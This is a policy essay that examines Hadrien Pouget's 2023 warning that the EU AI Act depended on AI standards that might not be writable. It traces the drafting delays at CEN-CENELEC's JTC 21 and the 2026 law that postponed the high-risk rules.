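# Hadrien Pouget's 2023 warning that the EU AI Act relied on standards that did not exist

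## The AI Act's reliance on standards, and what Pouget argued in January 2023

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest rules short of a ban apply to high-risk AI systems. A system counts as high-risk because of its use, such as hiring, credit scoring or law enforcement (Annex III), or because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device (Annex I). The provider, meaning the company or body that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must meet the Act's essential requirements (Articles 8 to 15). It must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs and documentation, inform users, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level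 of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

In January 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the EU AI Act, Hadrien Pouget of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, warned that the law depended on technical standards that did not exist and might be impossible to write.

### How a harmonised standard works

The essential requirements are general on purpose. Since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach, EU lawmakers have put only general requirements into product laws and left the technical detail to European standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. Engineers can then update a standard when technology changes, without lawmakers having to amend the law.

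*Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022), an explainer that Pouget first wrote and the other two updated in 2025, describes how a harmonised standard is made. The Commission sends a standardisation request that lists the subjects to cover and sets a delivery date. For the AI Act, the request went to CEN and CENELEC, two standards organisations independent of the EU institutions, whose joint committee JTC 21 drafts the texts. The drafters are experts from the national standards bodies, and CEN and CENELEC do not pay them. National bodies comment on a complete draft (the "enquiry") and later vote on the revised one. If the vote succeeds, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The Commission then assesses it against the request and the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

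Citation gives the standard legal effect. Under the AI Act's *Article 40*, a system that follows a cited standard is presumed to conform with the requirements that standard covers. Authorities must then disprove conformity, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers may instead interpret the law for themselves, but without that presumption.

Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to reduce the risks of their systems until the residual risk, which remains after all precautions, "is judged to be acceptable". Article 8 adds that providers must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. For a system that ranks job applicants, the Act sets no limit on how far the scores of men and women may diverge, and it does not specify whose judgement of "acceptable" counts. A standard would have to settle such questions. It could name the kinds of expert who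 should judge, explain when to consult the people affected, list known hazards and give methods for estimating the remaining risk.

In food safety, experts can set a maximum lead content in parts per million, and any laboratory can test a sample against it. Pouget and colleagues thought AI standards were unlikely to contain comparable numbers, because the field is too diverse and lacks decades of experience with stable product types. One legal analysis, *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, went further and called the Commission's original approach to risk acceptability unworkable. It recommended letting providers weigh reasonableness and costs against benefits, with more guidance from regulators.

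### The argument in Lawfare

Pouget had published technical papers on verifying AI systems before turning to policy. His article *The EU's AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards That Do Not Exist* appeared on 12 January 2023 in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security.

Pouget observed that the EU wanted to protect its citizens but also feared losing ground to the United States and China, which left it less room than usual to favour caution. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the later version from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled how to trade protection against innovation. Both texts called for "suitable" measures and "appropriate" metrics, which could be read strictly or loosely. That left the choice to the standard setters, who would set the threshold by defining tests and metrics, and would also describe the tools and processes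 for building a system that meets it. Pouget acknowledged that standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use them must typically show that its own solution protects people at least as well, and few companies would want to argue that with a regulator.

Standard setters could not avoid the choice by writing vague standards, because harmonised standards have to be "objectively verifiable". Pouget contrasted them with the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute, which called for organisations to develop, plan and document responses to their most significant risks but did not specify what those responses should be. Such guidance may help a company think about its risks, but it gives an inspector nothing to check.

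The requirement appeared in the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), which covered ten subjects, from risk management and data quality to accuracy and robustness. The draft was somewhat more flexible than Pouget's account suggests. Specifications could cover processes or methods as well as technology, and CEN and CENELEC had to provide verifiable criteria only "to the necessary extent and taking into account the state of the art". A footnote defined the state of the art as accepted good practice, which did not necessarily include research still at an experimental stage. A committee could read this as a requirement to provide the best available checks, even if they were inadequate.

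Most of the article is about whether they were good enough. Neural networks, the programs behind most recent advances in AI, learn their behaviour from data rather than from rules written by programmers. Pouget claimed that nobody knows how to build a state-of-the-art network that reliably respects safety and fundamental rights, and that nobody knows how to test whether a given network does. He found the second problem more worrying. It is also more damaging for a standard, since a committee with a good test could leave the building method to the companies.

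Pouget cited cases in which AI systems had surprised researchers. Some networks trained to identify objects in images had learned to recognise the background instead. Others relied on pixel patterns that were invisible to people and happened to work on the training data, which researchers discovered only when someone thought to test for it. Leading researchers had trained and tested OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released a few weeks before Pouget wrote, to refuse dangerous requests, but users found ways around the refusals within hours. Because tests catch the failures that somebody has foreseen, Pouget thought any set of tests for "robustness" or "accuracy" would probably have large gaps. He quoted Aleksander Madry, a machine learning researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on whether effective AI standards were technically feasible: "we are not there yet".

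For systems whose behaviour nobody can guarantee, the Act falls back on human oversight and transparency. If a person can see why the system reached a decision, that person can overrule it. Pouget considered this wishful thinking for the time being. LIME and SHAP, two well-known explanation tools, explain individual decisions but not how the system decides in general. Even their explanations of individual decisions can mislead. Pouget cited a 2020 study which showed that people can abuse both tools to make an untrustworthy model look reliable. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University said that "most of today's explainable A.I. is nonsense".

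Pouget attributed the failures to gaps in engineering knowledge, not to corner-cutting by companies. When a Tesla on Autopilot missed a stop sign and caused a fatal crash, or when hiring software introduced bias, there was no known test or expensive remedy that the engineers had skipped. If the world's leading engineers could not devise such tests, he saw little hope that a standards committee could.

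Pouget conceded that for narrow, low-risk applications, the imperfect tools then available might be enough when combined with standards for the specific application. He also wrote that rules on monitoring, documentation and record-keeping would be "invaluable" in weeding out bad systems. His pessimism was about neural networks in high-risk uses, and he hedged even that, writing that it "appears unlikely" that anyone could write standards that give "sufficient confidence" in a system's respect for health and fundamental rights.

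Pouget's argument depends on what counts as "sufficient". The examples show that testing misses serious failures, which nobody in the field would have disputed in 2023. They are weaker evidence that an adequate standard is out of reach, because the Act requires only that the residual risk be acceptable for a system's intended purpose, allowing for foreseeable misuse. A program that reads one type of X-ray has far fewer ways to go wrong than a chatbot that anyone can ask about anything, which is close to the worst case for a tester. Pouget did not specify a level of confidence that would have satisfied him, though the law did not specify one either. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti, 2026) lists much the same obstacles, including random variation in a system's behaviour and immature methods of evaluation, but still arrives at a workable scheme in which general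 standards prescribe processes and the evidence to collect, and separate documents for each sector set the thresholds.

### Three ways it could end

Pouget expected one of three outcomes. In the first, the committees write weak standards based on existing evaluation methods, some of which developers can game, and dangerous systems reach the market with official approval. He thought this might be the most likely result if the EU left the work entirely to standards organisations with large industry interests.

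The second outcome is that usable standards never arrive. Reviewers might keep rejecting vague drafts, in which case the Commission could write its own rules. If it did not, or if vague standards were approved, or if the Act took effect before the standards were ready, everyone would have to apply the law's general wording directly. For systems that need an outside check, notified bodies, the assessors designated by member states, would do this. National market surveillance authorities make the final decision on all products. Pouget expected these case-by-case decisions to be slow and expensive, and to vary between assessors.

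In the third outcome, the EU accepts that some systems cannot meet its requirements. Standards would be so general and demanding that they exclude neural networks from many high-risk uses, and developers would have to use simpler techniques or prove that their system deserves an exception. Pouget defended this option, arguing that if there is no suitable way to manage a system's risks, the system should change rather than the requirement. He expected this to happen with neural networks "barring leaps in knowledge within the next few years".

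Pouget mentions the possibility of late standards only once, in a conditional clause about the second outcome, which matters when judging the article by later events. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, and the preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists the delayed standards among the reasons why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. This is good evidence that the Act depended on standards and that they could be late, but weak evidence about neural networks, because a committee of unpaid volunteers can miss a deadline for many reasons.

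Pouget wrote that the EU had "recently mandated" CEN and CENELEC to develop the standards, but the Commission had only circulated a draft request, dated 5 December 2022. A note on the cover said that the Commission had neither adopted nor endorsed the text, and the period for comments had closed nine days before the article came out. The formal order, the European Commission's *M/593* (2023), dates from 22 May 2023. The committee JTC 21 had been meeting since June 2021 in anticipation of the order, but it had no mandate yet.

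Pouget also expected consultants from Ernst & Young, working for the EU, to vet the drafts. The European Commission later decided to assess the AI standards with its own staff, who use the same checklist the consultants would have used. One criterion is that tests must be reproducible and demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Another is that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. The second criterion gives some support to Pouget's view that the committee could not settle for describing good management.

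### Earlier warnings and later revisions

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had already argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), three months after the proposal, that standardisation was "arguably where the real rule-making" would occur. Because following a standard is cheaper and safer for a company than interpreting the law alone, they considered the choice voluntary mainly in theory. Their main objection was about legitimacy. Even a technical safety standard contains value judgements, such as how much risk is acceptable. Private bodies would make these judgements, consumer groups struggle to take part in those bodies, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over their standards. They also pointed out that under the draft most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems would assess themselves. If so, market surveillance authorities would have to make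 most of the improvised decisions in Pouget's second outcome, after the product was already on sale.

Delay was also a known danger. In *Harmonising Artificial Intelligence*, McFadden, Jones and colleagues (2021) found that the main European and international standards bodies had together published nine AI standards in 2019 and 2020, despite very ambitious plans. They cited an estimate by ISO, the international standards organisation, that a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. They also found too few experts for the size of the agenda, no clear budget, and no human rights organisation among the respondents to a Commission consultation on standardisation. Pouget took up the Act's dependence on standards and some of the worry about industry influence. His own contribution to this debate was his emphasis on technical feasibility.

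Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics and regulation, responded within the month in a blog post, *More Skeptical About Standards* (2023), calling the article "terrific". Bryson had a different worry of her own, that companies use standards too much for regulatory capture, meaning that they bend the rules to suit themselves. She was more hopeful than Pouget about the outcome, praising Sebastian Hallensleben, who led the European standards work, and predicting that "probably something good will come out".

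Pouget's emphasis shifted quickly. In April 2023 he published a longer essay, *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?*, with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. It gives the doubt about feasibility only one sentence and a footnote, and focuses on value judgements instead. He asked, for example, whether the "representativeness" of a dataset is a mathematical property, a legal issue or a moral question. Engineers who write standards for children's booster seats don't face such questions, because they understand the relevant measures and tests well. Pouget now compared AI with medicine, where standards also deal with complicated systems that nobody fully understands. He argued that standards work there because courts, expert witnesses and drug regulators make up for much of what the standards leave out. This comparison is slightly at odds with the January article.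 If medicine can manage with incomplete standards and strong institutions, then gaps in the tests for neural networks need not make AI standards unworkable, provided competent institutions support them.

By March 2024 he had developed the idea further with Ranj Zuhdi, a consultant on medical software. In *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) describe precise AI standards as difficult to develop, but do not repeat the earlier suggestion that they may be impossible. Their model of precision is the Commission's specification for tests that diagnose HIV and similar conditions, which sets how many experiments to run, who should administer the test, what to record and which thresholds to exceed. AI standards were far less precise. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, had examined eight promising ones and rated the maturity and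 detail of every one as middling or poor.

They gave two reasons for the gap. The first is technical and carries over from 2023. Engineers can take conventional software apart and check each piece, as they would with an engine, but a machine learning system is more like a human body, and only intensive testing reveals how it behaves. The second is that standard setters at CEN and CENELEC did not want to set acceptable levels of risk to fundamental rights. Better testing methods would not remove that reluctance, because the standard setters felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority to interpret the law in that way.

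One fact in the same article counts against the gloomier parts of the first. Between 2015 and March 2020, 240 AI-based medical devices obtained the CE mark, the sign of conformity with EU law, although no standard covered AI in medicine. Pouget and Zuhdi explain that most had narrow purposes and well-defined training data, so assessors felt able to judge them. In 2023 Pouget had made his exception for uses that were both narrow and low-risk, but these assessors had handled narrow uses in medicine, where mistakes can injure people. Their confidence does not prove that the devices were safe, and Pouget and Zuhdi warn that general-purpose models such as GPT-4 would be much harder to assess.

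To address these problems, Pouget recommended that the Commission itself issue guidelines or common specifications (technical rules that it may adopt without the standards organisations) for risks to fundamental rights. For instance, it could require further investigation of a job-evaluation system if scores consistently differed by 20 percent between protected groups. He also recommended that standards bodies adapt general AI standards to each domain and specify which technologies each standard covers. Because precise standards might prove hard to write, he argued that the EU should pay for AI experts at market surveillance authorities and notified bodies, who would have to judge systems if those standards were missing.

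## Why the standards missed their deadlines, 2021 to 2025

### Two requests and two missed dates

JTC 21 first met in June 2021, almost two years before the Commission formally requested the standards. The Commission released a first draft of its standardisation request on 20 May 2022 and adopted the final version, C(2023)3215, on 22 May 2023. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request, which gave them until 30 April 2025, a little over 23 months.

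The request covers ten subjects: risk management, dataset governance and quality, record-keeping through logs, transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management (including monitoring after sale) and conformity assessment (the procedures for checking that a system complies). In *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) counted about 35 pieces of work for these subjects, including supporting texts on terminology. They noted that JTC 21 shared about two thirds of its work with the international standards bodies or built it on their texts.

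According to the timeline that Pouget and colleagues compiled, forecasts of delay began in August 2024, when the chair of JTC 21 told the media to expect the standards by the end of 2025, about eight months late. In September CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays" to the Commission. By November the chair was aiming for late 2025 or early 2026, and in April 2025 the two organisations said that some of the work would run into 2026. The deadline passed on 30 April with no automatic consequence, because the request stayed in force. In mid-May journalists reported on an internal JTC 21 schedule that had most of the standards arriving shortly after 2 August 2026, when the first high-risk rules were then due to apply. Those standards would cover only part of what the law required.

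On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with a new one, C(2025)3871. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) kept the ten subjects, aligned the detailed requirements with the final text of the Act and set a new delivery date of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. CEN and CENELEC missed that date. In March Kilian and colleagues had already found that the committee's public work programme forecast a vote on the risk management standard on 30 September 2026, thirteen months after the new deadline.

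The new deadline in the decision is 2025 for both the standards and the final report, but JTC 21's secretariat later gave it as August 2026 in slides for member states' officials. Under Article 5 of the decision, the request expires on 28 February 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, lists one standard as published and the rest as still under development. Unless the Commission extends or replaces the request again, it could expire with much of the work unfinished.

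### The shortcuts of autumn 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee the whole standards programme, intervened twice. Both decisions appear in the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce for a JTC 21 task group. In one of these decisions, on 30 September 2025, the boards stopped registering new AI projects not directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause would last until the requested standards had been through public enquiry and the working group responsible had dealt with the comments.

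The second decision, taken at a meeting on 14–16 October, changed how JTC 21 writes and approves standards. CEN and CENELEC (2025) explained a week later that JTC 21 would set up a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The ordinary working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments". If the vote at the end of the public enquiry was positive, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote and publish directly. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

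The shortcut kept the enquiry, which was open to all national members and stakeholders, but dropped the formal vote. That vote gives national bodies some power over what happens to their comments, since drafters who ignore a country's objections risk a "no" from that country later. Under the shortcut, JTC 21 would publish the first version of the standard and deal with enquiry comments in the next. If a national body voted yes with reservations, the text that companies were about to use would not address them.

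The specialists drafting the standards objected almost at once. Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, reported strong opposition among them and called the suspension of the usual consensus process unprecedented. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) summarised a letter to CEN and CENELEC in which the leaders of several AI standards argued that giving the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. The fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a briefing by the law firm CMS. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and the chair of JTC 21 worked out an implementation plan with the project leaders to take account of their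 concerns.

In its next newsletter, ETUC reported mixed results by December. Work on the two trustworthiness drafts had sped up considerably, with enquiries planned for January and February 2026. The standards on datasets and bias were not yet working drafts, and the dataset group was asking for more contributors. The Commission had found that the cybersecurity draft needed a series of improvements to qualify as a harmonised standard, so its authors were completely rewriting it. The Commission also announced that it would assess every requested standard before its enquiry. That may prevent later rejections, but it adds another check for drafts that were already late.

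### What held up the work

Part of the delay came from the timing of the law. The final Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, almost 14 months into the 23 that the first request allowed, which left less than ten months to draft against a settled text. The existing international standards were also less useful than they looked. JTC 21 had to write its own risk standard because the international one on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, is about how an organisation manages its own risks, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. The rewritten request explains much less of the delay, because it came after the first deadline had passed and the Commission left the scope and technical content of the standards unchanged.

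The committee was also very large, with more than 300 experts and over 1,000 people in the national committees behind them, according to Kilian and colleagues. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and built a website that tracks the drafts, described it in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* as the largest and most inclusive committee anyone in the standards community had seen. A working group can pass a draft on only if its experts reach at least a consensus. In late 2025 the group on risk management was still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its text.

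The JTC 21 secretariat gave much the same account in the slides mentioned above, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), saying that consensus takes time and that many of the experts who had joined were new to standards drafting. At the committee's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials said that the delays were "largely linked to a shortage of technical expertise". Such a shortage is unsurprising, even in a committee of hundreds, because the work is unpaid and writing standards is harder than attending meetings and commenting. Kilian and colleagues also concluded that more technical experts needed to take part in the drafting itself.

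Smith also mentions heated debates over working methods, participation rules and governance. These probably caused delays in 2025, but they don't explain the first missed deadline well. CEN and CENELEC were reporting significant delays in September 2024, a year before the boards made their most divisive decision, which was a response to the delays.

Inexperience with fundamental rights is harder to assess, because most of the evidence is indirect. Pouget and Zuhdi found in 2024 that standard setters were reluctant to decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable. The Commission's request told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection, so the Commission evidently did not assume that the committee already had enough. A JTC 21 task group surveyed participants on their familiarity with those rights, among other things, and then proposed ways to make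 the committee more inclusive. The slow progress on the dataset and bias standards fits this explanation. Their drafters have to decide which groups a dataset should represent and which differences in outcome are unfair, and an engineering background is of limited help with either. But bias is also hard to measure, so the slow progress would also fit Pouget's explanation.

The 23 interviews by Kilian and colleagues are limited evidence of why the drafting was slow, and the study's account of the causes comes mainly from documents. The interviewees came from organisations that build AI systems, ranging from a firm of five people to one of about 4,000 and including the French model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. They would have to follow the standards, but only a small fraction of them took an active part in writing them. Most considered the August 2026 date impractical,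 estimating that compliance with a single standard typically takes 12 months. Kilian also has an interest in the deadlines, which the study recommends adjusting, as head of a company that tests AI systems and a board member of the German AI Association.

Some of the interviews touch on Pouget's concern. Companies did not know what evidence would demonstrate compliance, particularly for bias testing and robustness. One manufacturer could document how it had developed its systems but was unsure which methods of validating their performance would be acceptable. The complaint is mostly that nobody has chosen a method yet, and a standard could resolve it by choosing one, whether or not that method is good enough to satisfy Pouget.

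Pouget's own explanation, that the technical knowledge is missing, has some support from people close to the work. The Commission moved the deadline in 2025 because, it said, the subject matter was "technically complex and novel". The JTC 21 secretariat called the standards the first of their kind. Smith's blog post *What happened* goes furthest, attributing the delay partly to the regulator wanting standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". This is a serious problem for the drafters, because the request requires them to reflect the state of the art.

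None of them concludes that the standards cannot be written, though, and the Commission's "shortage of technical expertise" is a different problem from the one Pouget described. A committee can recruit more experts, but that will not help if nobody knows how to test a neural network properly. The boards' remedy, handing a draft to a few experts already on the committee, suggests that they thought the trouble was mainly procedural. It makes sense if the other members are arguing too much, but not if the science is missing.

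The request also gives the drafters some discretion, as the 2022 draft did. For accuracy, standards must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure suitable metrics and levels. They are to set tools and metrics for particular systems only "where justified". A committee can write much of that without knowing how to guarantee a network's behaviour. It can also leave out the hard parts. Pouget and colleagues note that working groups sometimes drop material that proves very controversial, which means the standard covers less of the request. So a standard that arrives on time does not prove that the committee solved the technical problem.

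### How long European standards usually take

Late standards are common in EU law, and Smith gives several examples. Until 2025 there were no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties under the Radio Equipment Directive, so nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive check by a notified body. Standards for the newer medical device rules were also late. The revision of the European cement standard, EN 197-1, has taken more than a decade, even though engineers understand cement well.

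There are also some general figures, although they disagree widely. Kilian and colleagues cite a CEN document from 2017 that gives a median of 28.5 months between a standardisation request and a finished standard. The ISO estimate mentioned earlier is about three years. The longest figure comes from the Commission's proposal of 6 October 2026 to reform European standard-setting, which would cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The newspaper does not explain when the six years begin, or whether they include standards that nobody requested. Applied to the AI standards, with the clock starting on 22 May 2023, the figures give these dates:

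| Yardstick | Length | Standards due |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline in the first request | 23 months | April 2025 |
| CEN median, cited by Kilian and colleagues | 28.5 months | October 2025 |
| ISO estimate | 3 years | May 2026 |
| Average the Commission is aiming for | 4 years | May 2027 |
| Current average, reported by The Brussels Times | 6 years | May 2029 |

Even by the most favourable of these measures, a typical standard would come out after both of the Commission's deadlines. The six-year average would give JTC 21 until 2029, or until June 2027 if counted from the committee's first meeting in June 2021. Even the earlier date is well after the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. The first AI standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, about three years and five months after the first request. That is slower than the CEN median but considerably faster than the average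 that the Commission wants to improve.

The reform would replace Regulation 1025/2012, the law on European standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). Under the proposal, the Commission would set clearer deadlines, clarify when it may use common specifications, and let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. Companies could also use interim results to support a claim of conformity. Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal. The Commission justified the changes by citing fields such as batteries, construction products, clean technologies and cybersecurity, so it evidently considers slowness a problem throughout the system.

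By a rough calculation, the missed deadlines add little to the case for infeasibility. If the CEN median is right, at least half of all requested standards would miss a 23-month deadline, and also the 27-month deadline that the second request effectively set. Assuming that standards which are impossible to write are certain to be late, lateness is at most twice as likely if Pouget was right about feasibility as if he was wrong. A reader who gave his claim a one in four chance in 2023 could therefore raise that to 40 percent at most. The true figure should be lower, since a new subject and an unusually large committee would have made these standards slower than the median anyway.

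## How the high-risk rules were postponed, 2025 to 2026

### The calls for a pause

Under the original Act, the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems, the safety components of regulated products. In late April 2025, just before the first deadline for the standards, the Commission was still talking about helping companies rather than postponing the rules. A spokesperson said the Commission might offer "alternative solutions" if the standards were late (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*).

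Reports of a possible postponement followed in May. Poland, which then chaired the Council, led a proposal to pause the Act until the technical standards were ready. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act's entry into application* (2025), the plan would also have widened the exemptions for small companies and spared some simple systems an outside assessment. Bertuzzi's *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act* (2025) reports that ministers discussed the idea in Luxembourg on 6 June. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told them that postponing parts of the Act was possible if standards and guidelines were not ready in time.

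The ministers disagreed about how far to go. Czechia wanted a two-year delay for every part of the Act that did not yet apply, while Spain supported simpler rules but not deregulation. Spain's minister spoke of "synchronizing our clocks" instead of stopping them, according to *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

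Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked on 3 July for a two-year "clock-stop" on the rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson, rejected the request the next day at the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He said there would be no pause or grace period because the law set the dates and the Commission had to enforce them. When a journalist pointed out that Virkkunen had just promised a decision on a pause within weeks, depending on the progress of the standards, Regnier replied that the standards "will be ready when they will be ready".

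In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, called for a pause in the high-risk stage. A few days later Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told members of the European Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was not on the table (Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*). When they asked about a partial pause, he said only that the Commission wanted to support companies. By the end of the month more governments favoured a delay than opposed one, but Spain, Austria, the Netherlands and Latvia were against it and Germany, France and Italy had not committed, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries divided over potential AI Act pause*. In November Germany and then France backed a 12-month pause (CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*).

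Two different arguments were behind these calls. Poland and Virkkunen objected to applying the rules before the standards existed, an objection that would no longer apply once JTC 21 finished them. Draghi wanted to wait "until we better understand the drawbacks" (Sifted, *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*), and the chief executives complained of "unclear, overlapping" regulations. Finished standards could make the rules clearer, but would not remove the overlaps or Draghi's doubts about the rules themselves. Only the argument about missing standards supports Pouget's claim that the law depended on them.

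### The Commission's proposal

The European Commission changed course on 19 November 2025 with its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (COM(2025) 836), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It would start the high-risk rules only after the Commission had adopted a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. Companies would then have six months to prepare for the Annex III rules and 12 months for the Annex I rules. If the decision was late or never came, the rules would start anyway, on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

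If the Commission had adopted its decision on 1 March 2027, the Annex III rules would have started on 1 September 2027, three months before their latest date, and the Annex I rules on 1 March 2028, five months before theirs. With a decision on 1 September 2027, both sets of rules would have started on their latest dates, because the waiting periods would have ended after those dates. A decision after 2 June 2027 could not have brought the Annex III rules forward.

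The supporting measures could include harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines. The proposal did not require all of these, or standards in particular, so in principle the Commission could have started the countdown to the high-risk rules with only its guidelines in place.

Tying the start of the rules to the availability of support appealed to the Commission because companies would not face the rules without it, and the rules could still start early if it arrived. A fixed delay would have required another forecast of when the standards would be ready.

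Laura Caroli, who had worked on the Parliament's side of the original negotiations, wrote in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (2025) that tying an early start to finished standards gave companies a reason to delay the standards until the latest dates applied. Companies were in a position to do this because their experts sit on the committees that write the standards. Caroli was also surprised that a Commission decision could bring forward the application of a law.

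She also criticised the Commission for not proposing the new dates separately, as a "quick fix" that might have passed within a couple of months. Instead it put them in a package with disputed changes on other subjects, such as the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias. If negotiations had continued past 2 August 2026, the original rules would have applied for a few months and then stopped applying.

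The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, saying that the amendments were technical and that it saw no alternatives it could meaningfully test and compare. The second claim is hard to accept for the timetable, because a fixed delay was an obvious alternative and Parliament and the Council chose it. The Commission estimated that the whole proposal would save €297 million to €433 million.

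### What Parliament and Council changed

Parliament and Council dropped the link to readiness and turned the Commission's latest dates into fixed ones:

| Systems | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III (uses such as hiring) | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission's decision, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I (regulated products) | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the decision, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

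The delay is therefore 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I, the longest that the Commission's proposal would have allowed. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does not explain directly why the link was removed, but it stresses legal certainty and the need to avoid further delays, and fixed dates help with both. A company can plan for 2 December 2027 without guessing when the Commission will act. It also gains nothing under the law by slowing down a standard, though it might still hope for a second postponement.

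The proposal would have delayed the rules until the supporting measures were ready, up to a final deadline. The preamble now states that the Commission "should ensure" that those measures are in place in time for the rules. This is a recital, which helps to interpret the law but creates no duty of its own, so the rules will start on the fixed dates whether or not the standards exist.

The two versions may have differed little in practice. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several standards were expected only by April 2027. To bring the Annex III rules forward, the Commission would then have had to assess them and adopt its decision by early June. Unless the committee had worked much faster, only a decision based on guidelines could have made a large difference.

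The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original Annex III rules would have applied. According to the Official Journal, Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, though the Parliament briefing mentioned earlier dates the adoption to 29 May. The presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July.

Most of the Act applied on schedule. The bans on certain practices, such as manipulative AI, have applied since 2 February 2025, and the obligations for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, although the chief executives had asked to delay those obligations too. Transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content started on 2 August 2026, but providers of generative systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output. New bans took effect that same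 day on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

The postponement also lets more high-risk systems qualify for an exemption. The Act exempts systems that are on the market before the rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The amending law clarifies that this exemption covers a type and model of system, not each individual copy. If a provider sells the first copy of a hiring program in November 2027, it can still sell that program in 2030 without meeting the essential requirements, provided that the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

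### Why the Commission did not write the rules itself

Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission respond to late standards by adopting common specifications, which give companies the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. It may do this if, for example, the standards organisations miss their deadline, and by September 2025 they had missed two. But the Commission had not used this power by the time the Omnibus became law, and the preamble lists common specifications among the things that were late.

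The Commission does not appear to have said publicly why it did not use this power, so the reasons are partly guesswork. Article 41 has a second condition, that the Commission does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period. This would have been difficult to argue when CEN and CENELEC were promising the standards for late 2026. The Commission would also have needed people who could write the specifications, and its own officials were blaming the delays on a shortage of technical expertise. If Pouget was right that nobody knows how to test neural networks adequately, the Commission would also have faced the same problem as JTC 21. His view is consistent with the Commission not using the power, but the legal and practical reasons would explain it equally well.

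The Commission's statements on alternatives to standards were inconsistent. The proposal named common specifications and guidelines as possible substitutes. One day later, a Commission official said there was "no plan B" to technical standards for complying with the high-risk requirements (Bertuzzi, 2025, *There's no plan B over AI Act's standards, EU Commission official says*). The official wanted to stress that the postponement had not slowed work on the standards. According to CADE, however, the Commission was also drafting fallback guidelines in case the standards were not ready by the 2027 deadline.

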